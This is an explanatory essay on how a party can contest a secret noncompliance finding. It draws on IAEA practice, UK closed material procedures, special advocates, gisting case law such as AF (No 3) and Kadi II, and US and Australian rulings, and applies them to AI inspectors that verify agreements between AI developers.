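# Contesting a noncompliance finding when the evidence must stay secret

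## Why a secret finding is hard to challenge

A finding is an inspector's statement that a party has or has not complied with an agreement. A noncompliance finding is only an allegation until a body with authority adopts it as a verdict. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, works in these two stages. Its inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the report to a Board of Governors made up of member states. The Board then decides whether the state has breached its obligations, as it did with Iran in September 2005.

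After an inspector reports a violation, the accused party can try to show before the verdict that the inspector made a mistake, and it normally starts by looking at the evidence. Sometimes showing it the evidence would expose a secret, such as a company's prices, an informant's name or the workings of a test. The accused party then can't respond to the evidence, and the accuser can't prove its case without revealing the secret. National-security courts, trade tribunals and arms-control bodies have all built procedures for this situation. Researchers who want AI systems to police agreements about AI will need one too, since the appeal of such systems is that they keep the evidence secret.

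### The right to see the case and answer it

One part of natural justice, a principle of common law, requires whoever decides a dispute to let each party learn the case against it and reply. Lawyers often call this rule *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). In 1962 the Privy Council in London, then the last court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, applied it to the case of Surinder Singh Kanda, a Malayan police inspector dismissed after a disciplinary hearing. The hearing officer had read a damaging report on Kanda by a board of inquiry, but Kanda had not received it. Lord Denning held that a right to be heard means little unless the accused knows what evidence the judge has read. Kanda did not have to prove that the report had influenced the officer, because the risk that it had was enough.

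The usual defence of the rule is that it makes decisions more accurate. The accused often knows the innocent explanation, and a decider who has heard only the accuser cannot tell a strong case from a weak one. In the English case *John v Rees* (1969), Mr Justice Megarry remarked that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". The rule also matters in practice for private agreements. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which governs the enforcement of arbitration awards across borders, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the losing party was unable to present its case. If two companies go to arbitration and one is not shown the evidence, they may end up with an award that no court will enforce.

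Courts sometimes act on evidence from one side alone, which lawyers call *ex parte* evidence. A judge issues a search warrant without first consulting the householder, because a warning would defeat the search. Two safeguards make this tolerable. The applicant must disclose facts that hurt its own application, and the other side later gets a hearing where it can see the evidence. A secret finding removes the second safeguard. The accused party may get a hearing, but the evidence remains one-sided because that party cannot see it.

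### Who inspects today

Arms control has the longest record of inspection between parties that distrust each other. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University ran a research sprint on its database of 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) counts 33 treaties in the data and *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts 31 agreements, but both report the same pattern. In agreements between two states, the states inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95 per cent. In agreements among several states, the states inspect each other in 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body that the treaty created inspects in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body inspects in 21 per cent.

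Under mutual inspection, the accuser sees the evidence for itself, but the inspected side is exposed. For thirteen years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors kept the same watch over a plant in Utah. An international secretariat exposes the inspected side less, but the accuser then depends on somebody else's report. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Treaty drafters seem to have preferred a secretariat where suspicion was highest. Chennery and colleagues find that institutional bodies handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, which follows a doubt about compliance, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small sample, and the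 data cover arrangements, not inspections or their results.

### What an AI inspector would do

An AI inspector is an AI system that reads a party's internal records under agreed rules and releases only a finding about compliance. It would let two rivals check each other closely without sending people into each other's offices. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that AI inspectors have an advantage over human ones because people notice and remember more than their task requires, while both sides can design and examine code that keeps and transmits nothing extra.

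The two sides first agree on what will run. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, a proposal from Google (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), the agreement covers the model, its instructions, the limits on what goes in and the complete list of answers that may come out. In the paper's simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, so the model receives two numbers and may answer only "first" or "second". In *Auditor in a box*, a post about a working prototype, the agreement is a written plan that both parties sign.

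The records then enter a sealed run, a computation on secret data in a protected machine that releases only an agreed output. The machine usually proposed is a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that issues signed proof of the program it ran and whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Rival states might not trust any single chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore places at least three sets of computers from separate suppliers in a guarded room inside the inspected party's own data centre. The inspected party trusts one set, the other side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Nothing leaves until the sets agree. The other side first receives commitments (short fingerprints that expose any later change to a record),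 then picks at random which records go in.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model reads the secret files. The model can list, open and search them, with a limit of, for example, 50 such requests per question. Each question yields one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. The inspected party also caps the number of questions, typically at 40. Each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a whole session releases at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits, roughly ten typed characters. That is too little to smuggle out a secret AI model or to give the reasons for a finding.

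Rowstron tested the prototype on public code for 21 computer-science papers, asking among other things whether the code did what the paper described. As a control, Rowstron then paired each body of code with the wrong paper, and the system correctly answered no to that question every time. Answers to looser questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, were less reliable. Between the two rounds, 18 of those answers changed although the code had not. Rowstron judged that these were the most borderline cases, which a one-word answer does not show.

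The protected hardware is less developed than the AI's ability to read the files. Rowstron only emulated the hardware, and the language model in the tests ran on an outside provider's servers, so file contents left the emulated environment. *Auditor in a box* does run in a real trusted execution environment, but its demonstration lets anyone sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and no hostile counterparty has yet tried to break it. Harack describes a more serious trial, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks that approach could work at scale today for commercial models. But *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, surveyed four commercial vendors' interfaces and found none that offers sealed inference with proof of what ran.

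For rules between great powers, everything described here is still a proposal. Harack would not rely on today's protected hardware to withstand a determined American or Chinese attack, and *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) leaves open whether the hardware's security assumptions are acceptable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an AI checker that both sides trust depends on favourable advances in AI, and MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of that work keeps a similar condition. The problem is much easier for two companies protecting commercial secrets than for two states.

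Even with better hardware, the two sides could still dispute whether the language model judged the records correctly. Harack favours code over people because both sides can check it down to the byte and prove it correct. This is true of the program that guards the exit, but Shumailov and colleagues concede that ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a language model always answers correctly. The sealed run can show that the agreed model read the agreed records, but not that it read them rightly, and the technical proposals offer less help with this problem. Cankaya observes that a mismatch in the checks does not reveal whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or misjudgement by the software. If a cheater can always plead malfunction, the threat of detection weakens, and if the other side treats every bug as a breach, the agreement collapses. The draft calls for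 an agreed procedure to tell these causes apart but leaves its content to others, as a partly political matter.

### A dispute between two developers

In an invented example, two rival AI developers, A and B, have agreed that a named human must make every purchase decision above a set value. An informant inside B tells A that B is breaking the rule, and A asks for an inspection. An AI inspector reads B's records of 2,000 such decisions and reports that an AI in effect made 40 of them. B says humans decided all 40 in meetings.

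The dispute depends on what "in effect" means. Even if every file bears a manager's signature, the AI inspector must judge whether the manager made the decision or merely approved an AI's choice. That is closer to Rowstron's question about code quality than to the question of whether a file exists. The total of 40 does little to settle the dispute, because an AI inspector that misjudges one honest decision in fifty would report about 40 breaches even if B had kept its word throughout.

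B's own records are the most obvious secret. A may not read them because they would show which suppliers B uses, what it pays and how many chips it has ordered. A receives a number it cannot check. If the AI inspector had cleared B, A would have been just as unable to argue that the inspector had overlooked something.

A has secrets of its own, chiefly the informant's identity. B would like to know who spoke to A, perhaps to show that the person bears a grudge, but A will refuse because the informant still works for B. Several proposals for checking AI agreements rely on informants. Of the six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), three depend on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Article X*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would maintain confidential reporting channels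 with the option of anonymity. Nuclear inspectors already face the same problem. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the IAEA compares a state's declarations with what its own inspectors collect and with other material, including what states volunteer about one another.

The AI inspector's instructions and thresholds may also be secret, possibly from both companies if a neutral body holds them. B could dispute a rule such as "count any approval given within a minute of the AI's recommendation" by pointing out that the meeting came first, but only if it has seen the rule. The argument for secrecy is that a party that knows the test in detail can satisfy it while defeating its purpose, and Harack adds that some tests, such as those for knowledge of biological weapons, are dangerous in themselves. Shumailov and colleagues would ideally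 have the parties agree on everything, including the prompt. Even *Auditor in a box*, with its signed plans, suggests that each side might run its own filter against manipulated records and keep the workings secret from the other.

| In the example | A, the accuser | B, the accused party |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the 2,000 records | Hidden | Open: they are B's own |
| Which 40 the AI inspector counted | Hidden, or a list of fingerprints at most | Depends on the rules |
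| Why it counted them | Hidden | Depends on the rules |
| Who the informant is | Known | Hidden |
| Instructions and thresholds | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

B is therefore better placed than the usual target of secret evidence. A terrorism suspect may have no idea what an intelligence service has intercepted, but B wrote the records and can reread them, unless it has lost some or the evidence came from outside its files. B lacks only the list of 40 purchases and the reasons, and the sealed run doesn't require withholding either. Rowstron's design encrypts a full log of the AI inspector's reasoning so that only the inspected party can open it, and Cankaya's can release the fingerprints of the suspicious records to both sides. If B doesn't get the list, someone has chosen to withhold it, most likely to protect the informant or the test. That choice may be reasonable. If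 all 40 purchases came from one team of six people, for example, the list would come close to identifying the informant. It is hard to say how far a gist, a summary specific enough for B to answer, could replace the list.

Without the list, B can defend itself only by defending all 2,000 decisions, and a denial on that scale persuades nobody. *Auditor in a box* argues that if a flag is wrong, exonerating evidence exists somewhere and the flagged party has every motive to produce it. This is partly right, but B can produce the evidence only if it knows where to look and has kept records. If managers agreed on a purchase in a meeting and nobody took minutes, B may be innocent and have no evidence to prove it.

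A is worse off in a different way. Identifying 40 purchase records among 2,000 takes about 280 bits, more than three times what Rowstron's budget would allow in a session, so under that cap A could not learn which purchases were at issue. If B answers with minutes of its meetings, those are B's secrets too, so A would have to take the deciding body's word that they were genuine and relevant. Courts designed their secrecy procedures mainly for cases where the accused cannot see the evidence, but with an AI inspector the accuser may see less than anyone.

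Three existing procedures offer models. In a closed material procedure, which is best developed in the United Kingdom, a judge may rely on evidence that one party never sees. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues for that party without taking its instructions. In some World Trade Organization disputes, panels have let a few named people on the other side read business secrets under strict conditions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an inspected state may shield unrelated secrets from the inspectors and comment on their findings before a council of member states considers them.

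## How much the accused must be told

A judge who relies on closed material can still give the accused a gist of it. Trade investigators use a similar tool, the non-confidential summary. Courts disagree about whether the accused has a right to a gist when giving one would damage national security. Some treat it as a minimum that the government must provide even then, while others let a judge weigh the damage or refuse a gist because of it.

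### The training camp and the bank account

The strict rule comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009). After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals whom he suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they might face torture at home. Eleven detainees complained to the court. A British tribunal had reviewed their detention partly on closed material, and special advocates had argued for them.

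The Court accepted that a government may sometimes keep evidence from a detainee, and that a special advocate can make up for part of the loss. But the advocate can't know whether the detainee was in another city on the day in question, and the detainee can say so only if he knows roughly what the government accuses him of. The Court therefore asked whether each detainee had received enough information to give his advocate effective instructions. If he had received only general assertions, and the tribunal had relied solely or decisively on closed material, his hearing was unfair.

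The Court examined nine of the cases on this point and found four of the hearings unfair. Its example of a sufficient allegation was that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could answer with an alibi, or with another reason for being there, without learning who had reported him. Two of the men who won had faced allegations about money. One had seen evidence that large sums passed through his bank account, and the other that he raised money by fraud. But the government had not shown either of them the key point, which was why it believed the money went to terrorists.

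Company B could easily end up in the position of those two men if it received the list of 40 purchases but not the test the AI inspector used to decide that an AI had "in effect" made them. B knows what it bought. It disputes that the records show a breach, so a gist that omits the inspector's reasoning on that point would not help it, however many records the gist listed.

Four months after the Strasbourg judgment, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the same rule in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. The case concerned three men under control orders, which kept them at home for much of the day and restricted whom they could meet. Lord Phillips held that each man must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, though not the details or the sources of the evidence. Otherwise the hearing is unfair, "however cogent the case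 based on the closed materials may be".

Those words ruled out an argument made throughout the litigation. In an earlier round, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2008), the High Court had considered whether a hearing could be fair without meaningful disclosure if nobody could conceive of an answer to the government's case. Lord Phillips recalled Megarry's remark about open and shut cases. He also thought that a suspect's family and the public would not trust a ruling if they could not learn the reasons for it. Lord Hoffmann reluctantly agreed with the result, because he thought Strasbourg was wrong and feared that its ruling would destroy the control order system.

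### Disclose or do without

The minimum does not force a government to reveal anything. Under the control order legislation, if the Home Secretary refused to disclose or summarise something the court required, the court could exclude the matter from consideration. The Justice and Security Act 2013, which brought closed material procedures into ordinary civil cases in Britain, gives ministers a similar choice. The High Court judge Ouseley (2017) sets out the steps in *K, A & B v Secretary of State for Defence*. The judge first makes sure that the government has disclosed everything it safely can, then identifies what else a fair hearing requires and refuses permission to withhold it. The minister may still keep that material secret without breaching a court order, but can no longer rely on it. After AF (No 3), the Home Secretary revoked AF's control order rather than tell him more.

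In the dispute between the two developers, this would never oblige A to expose its informant, but A would have to decide whether the accusation was worth disclosing the gist. Some true accusations would fail, as Lord Hoffmann feared, because the accuser could not make them specific without giving away the source. Fewer should fail where an AI inspector has read the accused party's own records, since A can drop what the informant said and still rely on what the inspector found.

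The European Union's Court of Justice reached a similar position in 2013. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had been fighting a freeze on his European assets since 2001, when a committee of the UN Security Council listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. He won a first case in 2008, after which the European Commission sent him the committee's summary of reasons and kept the freeze in place. In the second case, Kadi II, the court held that the authorities must tell a listed person the reasons and, if he disputes them, show that at least one is well founded, rather than require him to disprove them.

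The court then went through the reasons in the summary. One was that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The court rejected this as too vague to answer, because the summary did not name the firms or the extremists and gave no dates. It found other reasons specific enough, but Kadi had answered them and the authorities had no evidence to rebut his answers, so the court did not uphold the freeze. An authority can therefore provide a gist that meets the minimum and still lose the case. Kadi II also allows a court to give secret evidence less weight because the accused could not comment on it.

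In ZZ, decided a few weeks before Kadi II, the same court held that a state may withhold evidence whose release would endanger its security, but must always tell the person the essence of the grounds for its decision. The case concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived in Britain for years when the Home Secretary refused to let him back in on security grounds. Ouseley records that an English appeal court later explained that the rule in ZZ was strict because free movement is among EU citizens' most important rights and because the EU directive at issue expressly promised them information.

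### Is there anything between the minimum and nothing?

After *AF (No 3)*, English judges described a spectrum running from detention and asset freezes, where the accused must be given the gist of the case against them, to disputes about security clearance. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his clearance claimed discrimination, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold the gist. The judges noted that his liberty was not at stake, that he knew something of the case against him, and that a special advocate could test the discrimination claim without his help.

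Three people said they had spied for Britain in Afghanistan and wanted protection. The government replied that they were lying about core parts of their claim, but would not say openly which parts or why. Ouseley considered a threat to life more serious than a lost job, but he ranked the case below a control order because the government had taken no action against the claimants. He concluded that the court might have to weigh the importance of each undisclosed item against the harm that disclosure would do.

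In March 2026 another High Court judge, Mr Justice Chamberlain, rejected this middle ground in a case brought by Fahad Ansari, a solicitor who acts for Hamas in its attempt to leave Britain's list of banned organisations. In August 2025 police had used a power that requires no suspicion to stop Ansari on his way home from a family holiday in Ireland, and had copied the contents of his phone. He challenged the search, and when the police relied on closed material, he asked for a gist of it.

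Tan (2026), in *Policing Disclosure*, sets out Chamberlain's reasoning. The minimum is by definition the least a person needs to instruct a special advocate effectively. If a court ordered disclosure that damaged national security but fell short of the minimum, the country would suffer the damage and the person would still be unable to mount an effective challenge. Chamberlain saw no reason to accept that result. He added that courts are badly placed to decide how much damage to national security is tolerable in each kind of case. A court should therefore ask only whether the case calls for the minimum and, if so, what the gist must contain. Administrative Court Blog's *Enhanced AF3 disclosure and the inspection of mobile phone contents* (2026) calls the decision a "significant repudiation" of earlier High Court cases.

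The first part of this argument assumes that disclosure does not help the accused until it reaches the minimum. That is plausible for a single allegation but not for a finding with 40 parts. If B learned the details of ten purchases, it could check them, and if all ten proved innocent, the deciding body would have good reason to doubt the other thirty. Chamberlain's rule can still work if the deciding body applies it to each allegation separately. A could then rely on the ten purchases it had described but would have to drop the rest.

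The boundary is also less sharp than an either-or rule suggests. Ouseley cites a Court of Appeal decision that reads the minimum as enough information to deny or refute the essential allegations "so far as possible". A judge who thinks a full gist dangerous may decide that a thin one is enough, so the minimum itself can vary on a sliding scale. Tan, who welcomes the decision, also notes that it leaves open which cases call for the minimum, and commentators have found the courts inconsistent on this question.

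Still, the earlier cases support a sliding scale less than their language suggests. In Tariq and the two later appeals that Ouseley relied on, the courts approved what the person had already received, and Ouseley conceded that they had set out no clear test for cases in the middle of the scale. Chamberlain's point about institutions also applies well to agreements on AI. A deciding body would find it very hard to weigh an informant's safety against a fair hearing for B during a dispute, but the parties could settle in advance what every gist must contain.

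Chamberlain's ruling may not last. He refused Ansari permission to appeal on 7 April, according to the campaign group CAGE's *Fahad Ansari goes to Court of Appeal* (2026), but in May the Court of Appeal halted the case while it considers what the police must disclose. Computer Weekly's *Police wrongly identified solicitor Fahad Ansari as Hamas member* (2026) reports the halt and also describes a mistake in the police paperwork. An officer assessing the risk had written "Hamas" under "membership of a known group". He later said he had meant that Ansari worked as a solicitor for Hamas, and that nobody else involved in the stop saw the note. Ansari's lawyers could attack the note because they had it. If it had been in closed material, a special advocate would probably still have caught the mistake, since Ansari's work for Hamas was public. A special advocate would have less chance of catching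 a mistake about something that only Ansari knew.

### Which decisions call for the minimum

The starting point under the 2013 Act is that material is not disclosed if disclosure would damage national security. The High Court judge Farbey (2026) restated in August 2026, in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, that the court must then let the government withhold the material, without weighing anything against the damage. The minimum is an exception that depends on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair hearing, which covers disputes about a person's "civil rights and obligations".

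The case of C3 shows how much can depend on that phrase. C3 is a British woman in a camp in north-east Syria with three of her four children. The authorities there will not let the family leave without an official British request. The Foreign Secretary agreed in August 2024 to help but changed his mind in April 2025, citing a risk to national security. Jay (2026), in *C3 v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, accepted that the family had a fairly strong argument that they would get the help if not for the security objection. He still refused them the minimum disclosure. Consular help is a discretionary act of government, like decisions on tax or deportation, and in his view Article 6 does not apply to it.

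Jay placed the case at "the top end" of the spectrum and said he would have ordered further disclosure if Article 6 had applied. He also observed that the special advocates, though excellent, were hampered by having no instructions from C3. The Strasbourg judges had based the minimum disclosure requirement on this difficulty, and C3 faces it as much as any detainee did. The kind of decision she was challenging mattered more than what she stood to lose or whether she could answer the case.

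Ansari lost for a different reason. Chamberlain assumed that Article 6 applied but compared the phone search to a search warrant, for which the Supreme Court had already refused to require the minimum. A search involves no accusation and does not change the person's legal position. If a prosecution follows, the accused gets the full protection of a criminal trial. By the same reasoning, in an AI agreement, A would not owe B a gist before an AI inspector read B's records, but would owe one before a deciding body penalised B for what the inspector found. However, if the inspection leaked B's secrets, a later hearing would not repair the damage.

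Companies, like people, can claim the minimum disclosure. When the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank, the bank went to court, and a judge held that it was entitled to the same standard of disclosure. The Treasury appealed and lost in 2010 (Neuberger, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*). A company that loses its supply of chips because a deciding body has found it in breach would have a comparable claim, and would keep it after the penalty ended. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* reports Chamberlain's view that the same standard applies to claims about past harm, since otherwise a government could escape disclosure by releasing a detainee just before disclosure was due. A state accused of breaking a treaty has no such right under the Convention, so the treaty would have to provide one.

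### Courts without a fixed minimum

The High Court of Australia declined to set a fixed minimum for what the accused must be told in *SDCV v Director-General of Security* (2022). SDCV, the court's pseudonym for him, lost his visa after the domestic intelligence agency judged him a security risk. When he appealed to the Federal Court, a statute let the judges read evidence that a minister had certified as secret but barred them from showing it to him or his lawyers. He argued that the statute made the court act unfairly, which the constitution does not permit.

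He lost by four judges to three. The majority thought the scheme as a whole caused him no practical injustice. They reasoned that the statute helped him by letting the judges check how the tribunal had used the certified evidence, which they could not have done if that evidence had stayed out of court altogether. They also did not follow the British cases, because those cases rested on the European Convention, which has no Australian counterpart. The dissenting judges thought that no court should decide against a person on evidence that the person has no fair chance to answer.

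The majority had a point that judges who can read the secret evidence may find mistakes in it, while judges who cannot must either ignore it or trust the government. But a judge reading alone, like the hearing officer in Kanda's case, does not hear how the accused would answer the evidence, and SDCV did not even have a special advocate. If an agreement between two AI developers followed the Australian model, B would depend entirely on the deciding body to guess what B would have said.

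The UK Supreme Court's December 2025 ruling in a Northern Ireland inquest concerns the harm a gist can do. Loyalist gunmen shot Liam Paul Thompson in Belfast in 1994 after passing through a hole in the barrier between two neighbourhoods. His family suspects that the security forces knew of the danger. The coroner accepted that police files on the case must stay secret but wanted to publish a gist of one folder. The Chief Constable objected to her first version but accepted her second. The Secretary of State objected to both because either might confirm or deny that an informer was involved.

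Sales and Stephens (2025), in *Application by the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland for Judicial Review*, explain why even a denial can be dangerous. If a government denies that one suspected man was its agent, its silence about the next man looks like confirmation. Informers elsewhere, including abroad, may also see what the state discloses and stop talking. When the two officials disagreed, the Supreme Court preferred the view of the Secretary of State, who could consult every interested agency and was politically accountable for the judgement. A court will normally accept such an assessment of the harm unless it is irrational, lacks evidence or omits something relevant. The court then decides for itself whether the harm outweighs the case for openness.

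The ruling is consistent with AF (No 3). Nobody was using the folder to impose a penalty on the Thompson family, and an inquest has no closed material procedure, so the coroner must exclude any evidence that cannot be published. In a control order case, the judge can answer a minister's fears by telling him to do without the evidence. That would not have helped the family, who wanted the evidence used. In the dispute between the two developers, A's view of the danger to its informant would deserve similar respect, but only as a reason for A to drop the evidence. If A could both rely on the informant and decide how little B learned, the minimum would not protect B.

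When the secret has nothing to do with national security, English courts do weigh openness against the harm of disclosure. Farbey did this for some of the evidence in the case of a former senior officer who wanted to see material from an inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by British forces in Afghanistan. She took her own view rather than deferring to the inquiry's chair, but still withheld everything that remained secret. Some of the material had already been released as gists, which special advocates for the Afghan families had agreed with the chair. Negotiating gists in this way might work better for an agreement that protects commercial secrets than having a judge rule on each document.

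### Companies in American courts

American courts have given companies a weaker guarantee. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy uses for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted the projects, and President Obama then ordered the company to sell them. In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the government had taken the company's property without due process. The government had to tell the company of the action, give it access to the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but the court did not require the government to disclose anything classified.

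This rule is easier to apply than the European one because a judge needs to know only whether a document is classified. But it guarantees the company less, because if all the important evidence is classified, the documents it receives may not explain the decision. An AI agreement that copied the Ralls rule would let each party withhold evidence from the other by classifying it.

The Supreme Court avoided this question in the TikTok case. In April 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or have it barred from the United States. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not read, and TikTok objected. When the Court upheld the law in January 2025, it said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch, agreeing with the result, welcomed that choice and wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. A body deciding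 a noncompliance case can likewise first ask whether the evidence both sides have seen is enough. But in the dispute between the two developers, almost no evidence is open to both sides, so the body would immediately have to decide whether the accused must be given a gist of the secret evidence.

### Three gists for company B

Suppose again that all 40 purchases came from one team of six people, and that the informant is one of them. About 300 people at B work on purchasing. A, or the body that runs the AI inspector, might begin with a vague gist:

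> In the past year an AI system in effect made some purchase decisions that the agreement reserves for a named human.

This protects the informant well. B learns that somebody suspected it, which it could guess from the inspection, and any of the 300 might have spoken. But B still has all 2,000 decisions to defend. Strasbourg would call this a general assertion, and it has the same faults as the Albanian allegation against Kadi. A more specific gist might run:

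> Between April and June, managers approved 40 purchases of computing equipment within a minute of an AI's recommendation. The records contain no earlier discussion among humans.

B can now respond by looking up that quarter's equipment purchases, searching calendars for meetings the inspector missed, and arguing that a manager who has discussed a purchase for a week may reasonably approve it in ten seconds. Like the allegation about the training camp, the gist gives a place and a time. It also explains why the records are taken to show a breach. The gist therefore comes close to the AF (No 3) minimum.

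The second gist alone narrows the informant to everyone who buys computing equipment, perhaps 30 people, but B can narrow the group further by running the same test on its own records. If only one team shows the pattern, B has found the six. An accused company that knows the rule behind a finding can often reconstruct much of the finding this way. The gist also reveals part of the test, and B's managers might learn to wait two minutes.

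The most specific gist would list the 40 purchases with a reason for each and add what the informant said:

> In April the head of the team told colleagues to sign whatever the system recommended.

B could now contest each purchase separately, and could ask the head of the team what the remark meant or whether anyone had made it. But only the people who heard the remark could have reported it, so if the head spoke to four colleagues, the informant must be one of them.

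Disclosing the list puts the informant at much less risk than disclosing the remark, because B can identify the list's contents by rerunning the test, while the remark could have come from only a handful of people. If the deciding body would convict B on the records alone, A can leave the remark out of both the gist and the case. If the remark is what persuades the deciding body that the managers were rubber-stamping, B must be told about it, for the same reason that the two men in Strasbourg had to be told why the government thought their money went to terrorists.

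A can protect its informant better by inspecting on a regular schedule than by giving B a vaguer gist. When an inspection follows a tip, B can ask who was in a position to give one. If the AI inspector read all of B's purchase records every quarter, it would have found the same 40 purchases with or without an informant, and B could not use the list to work out who had spoken. The gists would also need the same form every time. If A once assured B that no informant was involved, its silence the next time would suggest that there was one.

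## Cleared lawyers who see what the accused cannot

Even with a good gist, Company B might be unable to test whatever A kept back. In British courts, a special advocate does this testing. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration appeals on security grounds and later extended it to detention and control orders. In ordinary civil claims, a minister who thought a document too dangerous to disclose could only claim public interest immunity, which removes the document from the case for both sides. A government accused of complicity in torture might then have to pay a settlement because it could not use the files that supported its defence. In 2011 the Supreme Court held in *Al Rawi v Security Service* that only Parliament could introduce a closed procedure for damages claims, and Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

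### From the application to the two judgments

The procedure starts when a party, nearly always a minister, asks the court to declare that it may consider closed material in the case. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice". The minister need only produce enough material to meet these conditions, so the judge often decides before anyone has gone through all the files. Parliament required a review of the Act after five years, and Ouseley, by then a former judge, carried it out. In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), he found that judges could refuse a declaration even when the minister had met both conditions, but had never done so. Claimants had asked them to refuse,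 arguing that closed hearings are unfair, and the judges had answered that this was an objection to the Act itself.

The Attorney General, who also advises the government on law, appoints the special advocate. Chamberlain (2026) recounts in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that some of the first terrorism detainees refused to deal with lawyers chosen this way. In 2005 a parliamentary committee recommended letting the excluded party nominate an advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers, and nearly all excluded parties have done so since. The government still runs what lawyers call a taint check, which looks at the secrets each nominee learned in earlier cases, because the nominee might accidentally reveal one to the new client. Ouseley thought not every appointment needed one. In *Closed material procedure* (2024), its reply to his review, the UK government insisted on the check even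 for first-time advocates.

The advocate can talk freely to the client and the client's ordinary lawyers until the government serves the closed material. After that, the advocate needs the judge's permission to send them any message about the case, and the government sees the proposed wording and may object. The client can keep writing, but without permission the advocate can only acknowledge receipt. These limits are strict because a question can reveal a secret. For example, if an advocate asks a suspect whether he was in Leeds on 4 March, the suspect learns that somebody in Leeds was watching him. If a party has two advocates, the government may serve the material on one first so the other can keep taking the client's account. The two cannot discuss the material in the meantime.

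The advocate then tries to get as much material as possible disclosed to the client. The government gives the advocate everything relevant, the advocate lists the passages the client should see, and the government responds to each. They settle many of these by deleting a name or agreeing on a gist. They may also agree on a question that directs the client to an issue without revealing why it matters. The judge rules on the rest, often passage by passage. If the government loses and would rather do without a passage than disclose it, the judge can make it concede a point the passage would have helped the client prove. Ouseley's review found no case in which the government had withheld a passage after losing.

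In the closed part of the trial, the advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses, call evidence and argue the law while the client and the ordinary lawyers stay outside. The judge may then write an open judgment and a closed one. The government has five days to object to anything in the open judgment before the client receives it. No rule gives the advocate a similar chance to argue for moving part of the closed judgment into the open one, although judges do consider such arguments. A client may therefore lose for reasons he never learns. The advocate can ask permission to advise him on an appeal, but judges do not grant it routinely.

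### Thirteen applications in a year

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 applications for a declaration in the twelve months to 24 June 2025. Secretaries of State made 12 of them, and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster made the other while defending an order against a company called FTDI Holding. Judges made 16 declarations, some of them on applications from earlier years, and gave five closed and six open judgments deciding the substance of a case. They revoked no declarations, though by law the judge must reconsider each one once the argument over disclosure is finished. Ouseley had found no revocations either.

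Eleven of the 12 applications by Secretaries of State concerned Afghans who wanted to come to Britain or bring relatives there, mostly under a scheme for people who had worked with British forces. The timing suggests that one reason was a data leak. In February 2022 a defence official mistakenly emailed out a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 applicants, and from September 2023 to July 2025 a court order prohibited the press from reporting the leak or the order itself. Ministers could hardly explain some of their decisions about Afghans without mentioning the leak.

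Closed cases can take years. Police in Northern Ireland arrested two people over incendiary devices, and the two sued for wrongful arrest. The police applied for a declaration in January 2016, and the court dismissed the claims in 2025. Ouseley thought much of the delay unavoidable, since every new document starts another argument about disclosure and few court staff have the necessary clearance. By contrast, the judge took four days to grant the declaration against FTDI Holding. An agreement on AI that copied the procedure would need its own deadlines, or an accused company could wait years to clear its name.

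### What an advocate can find without the client

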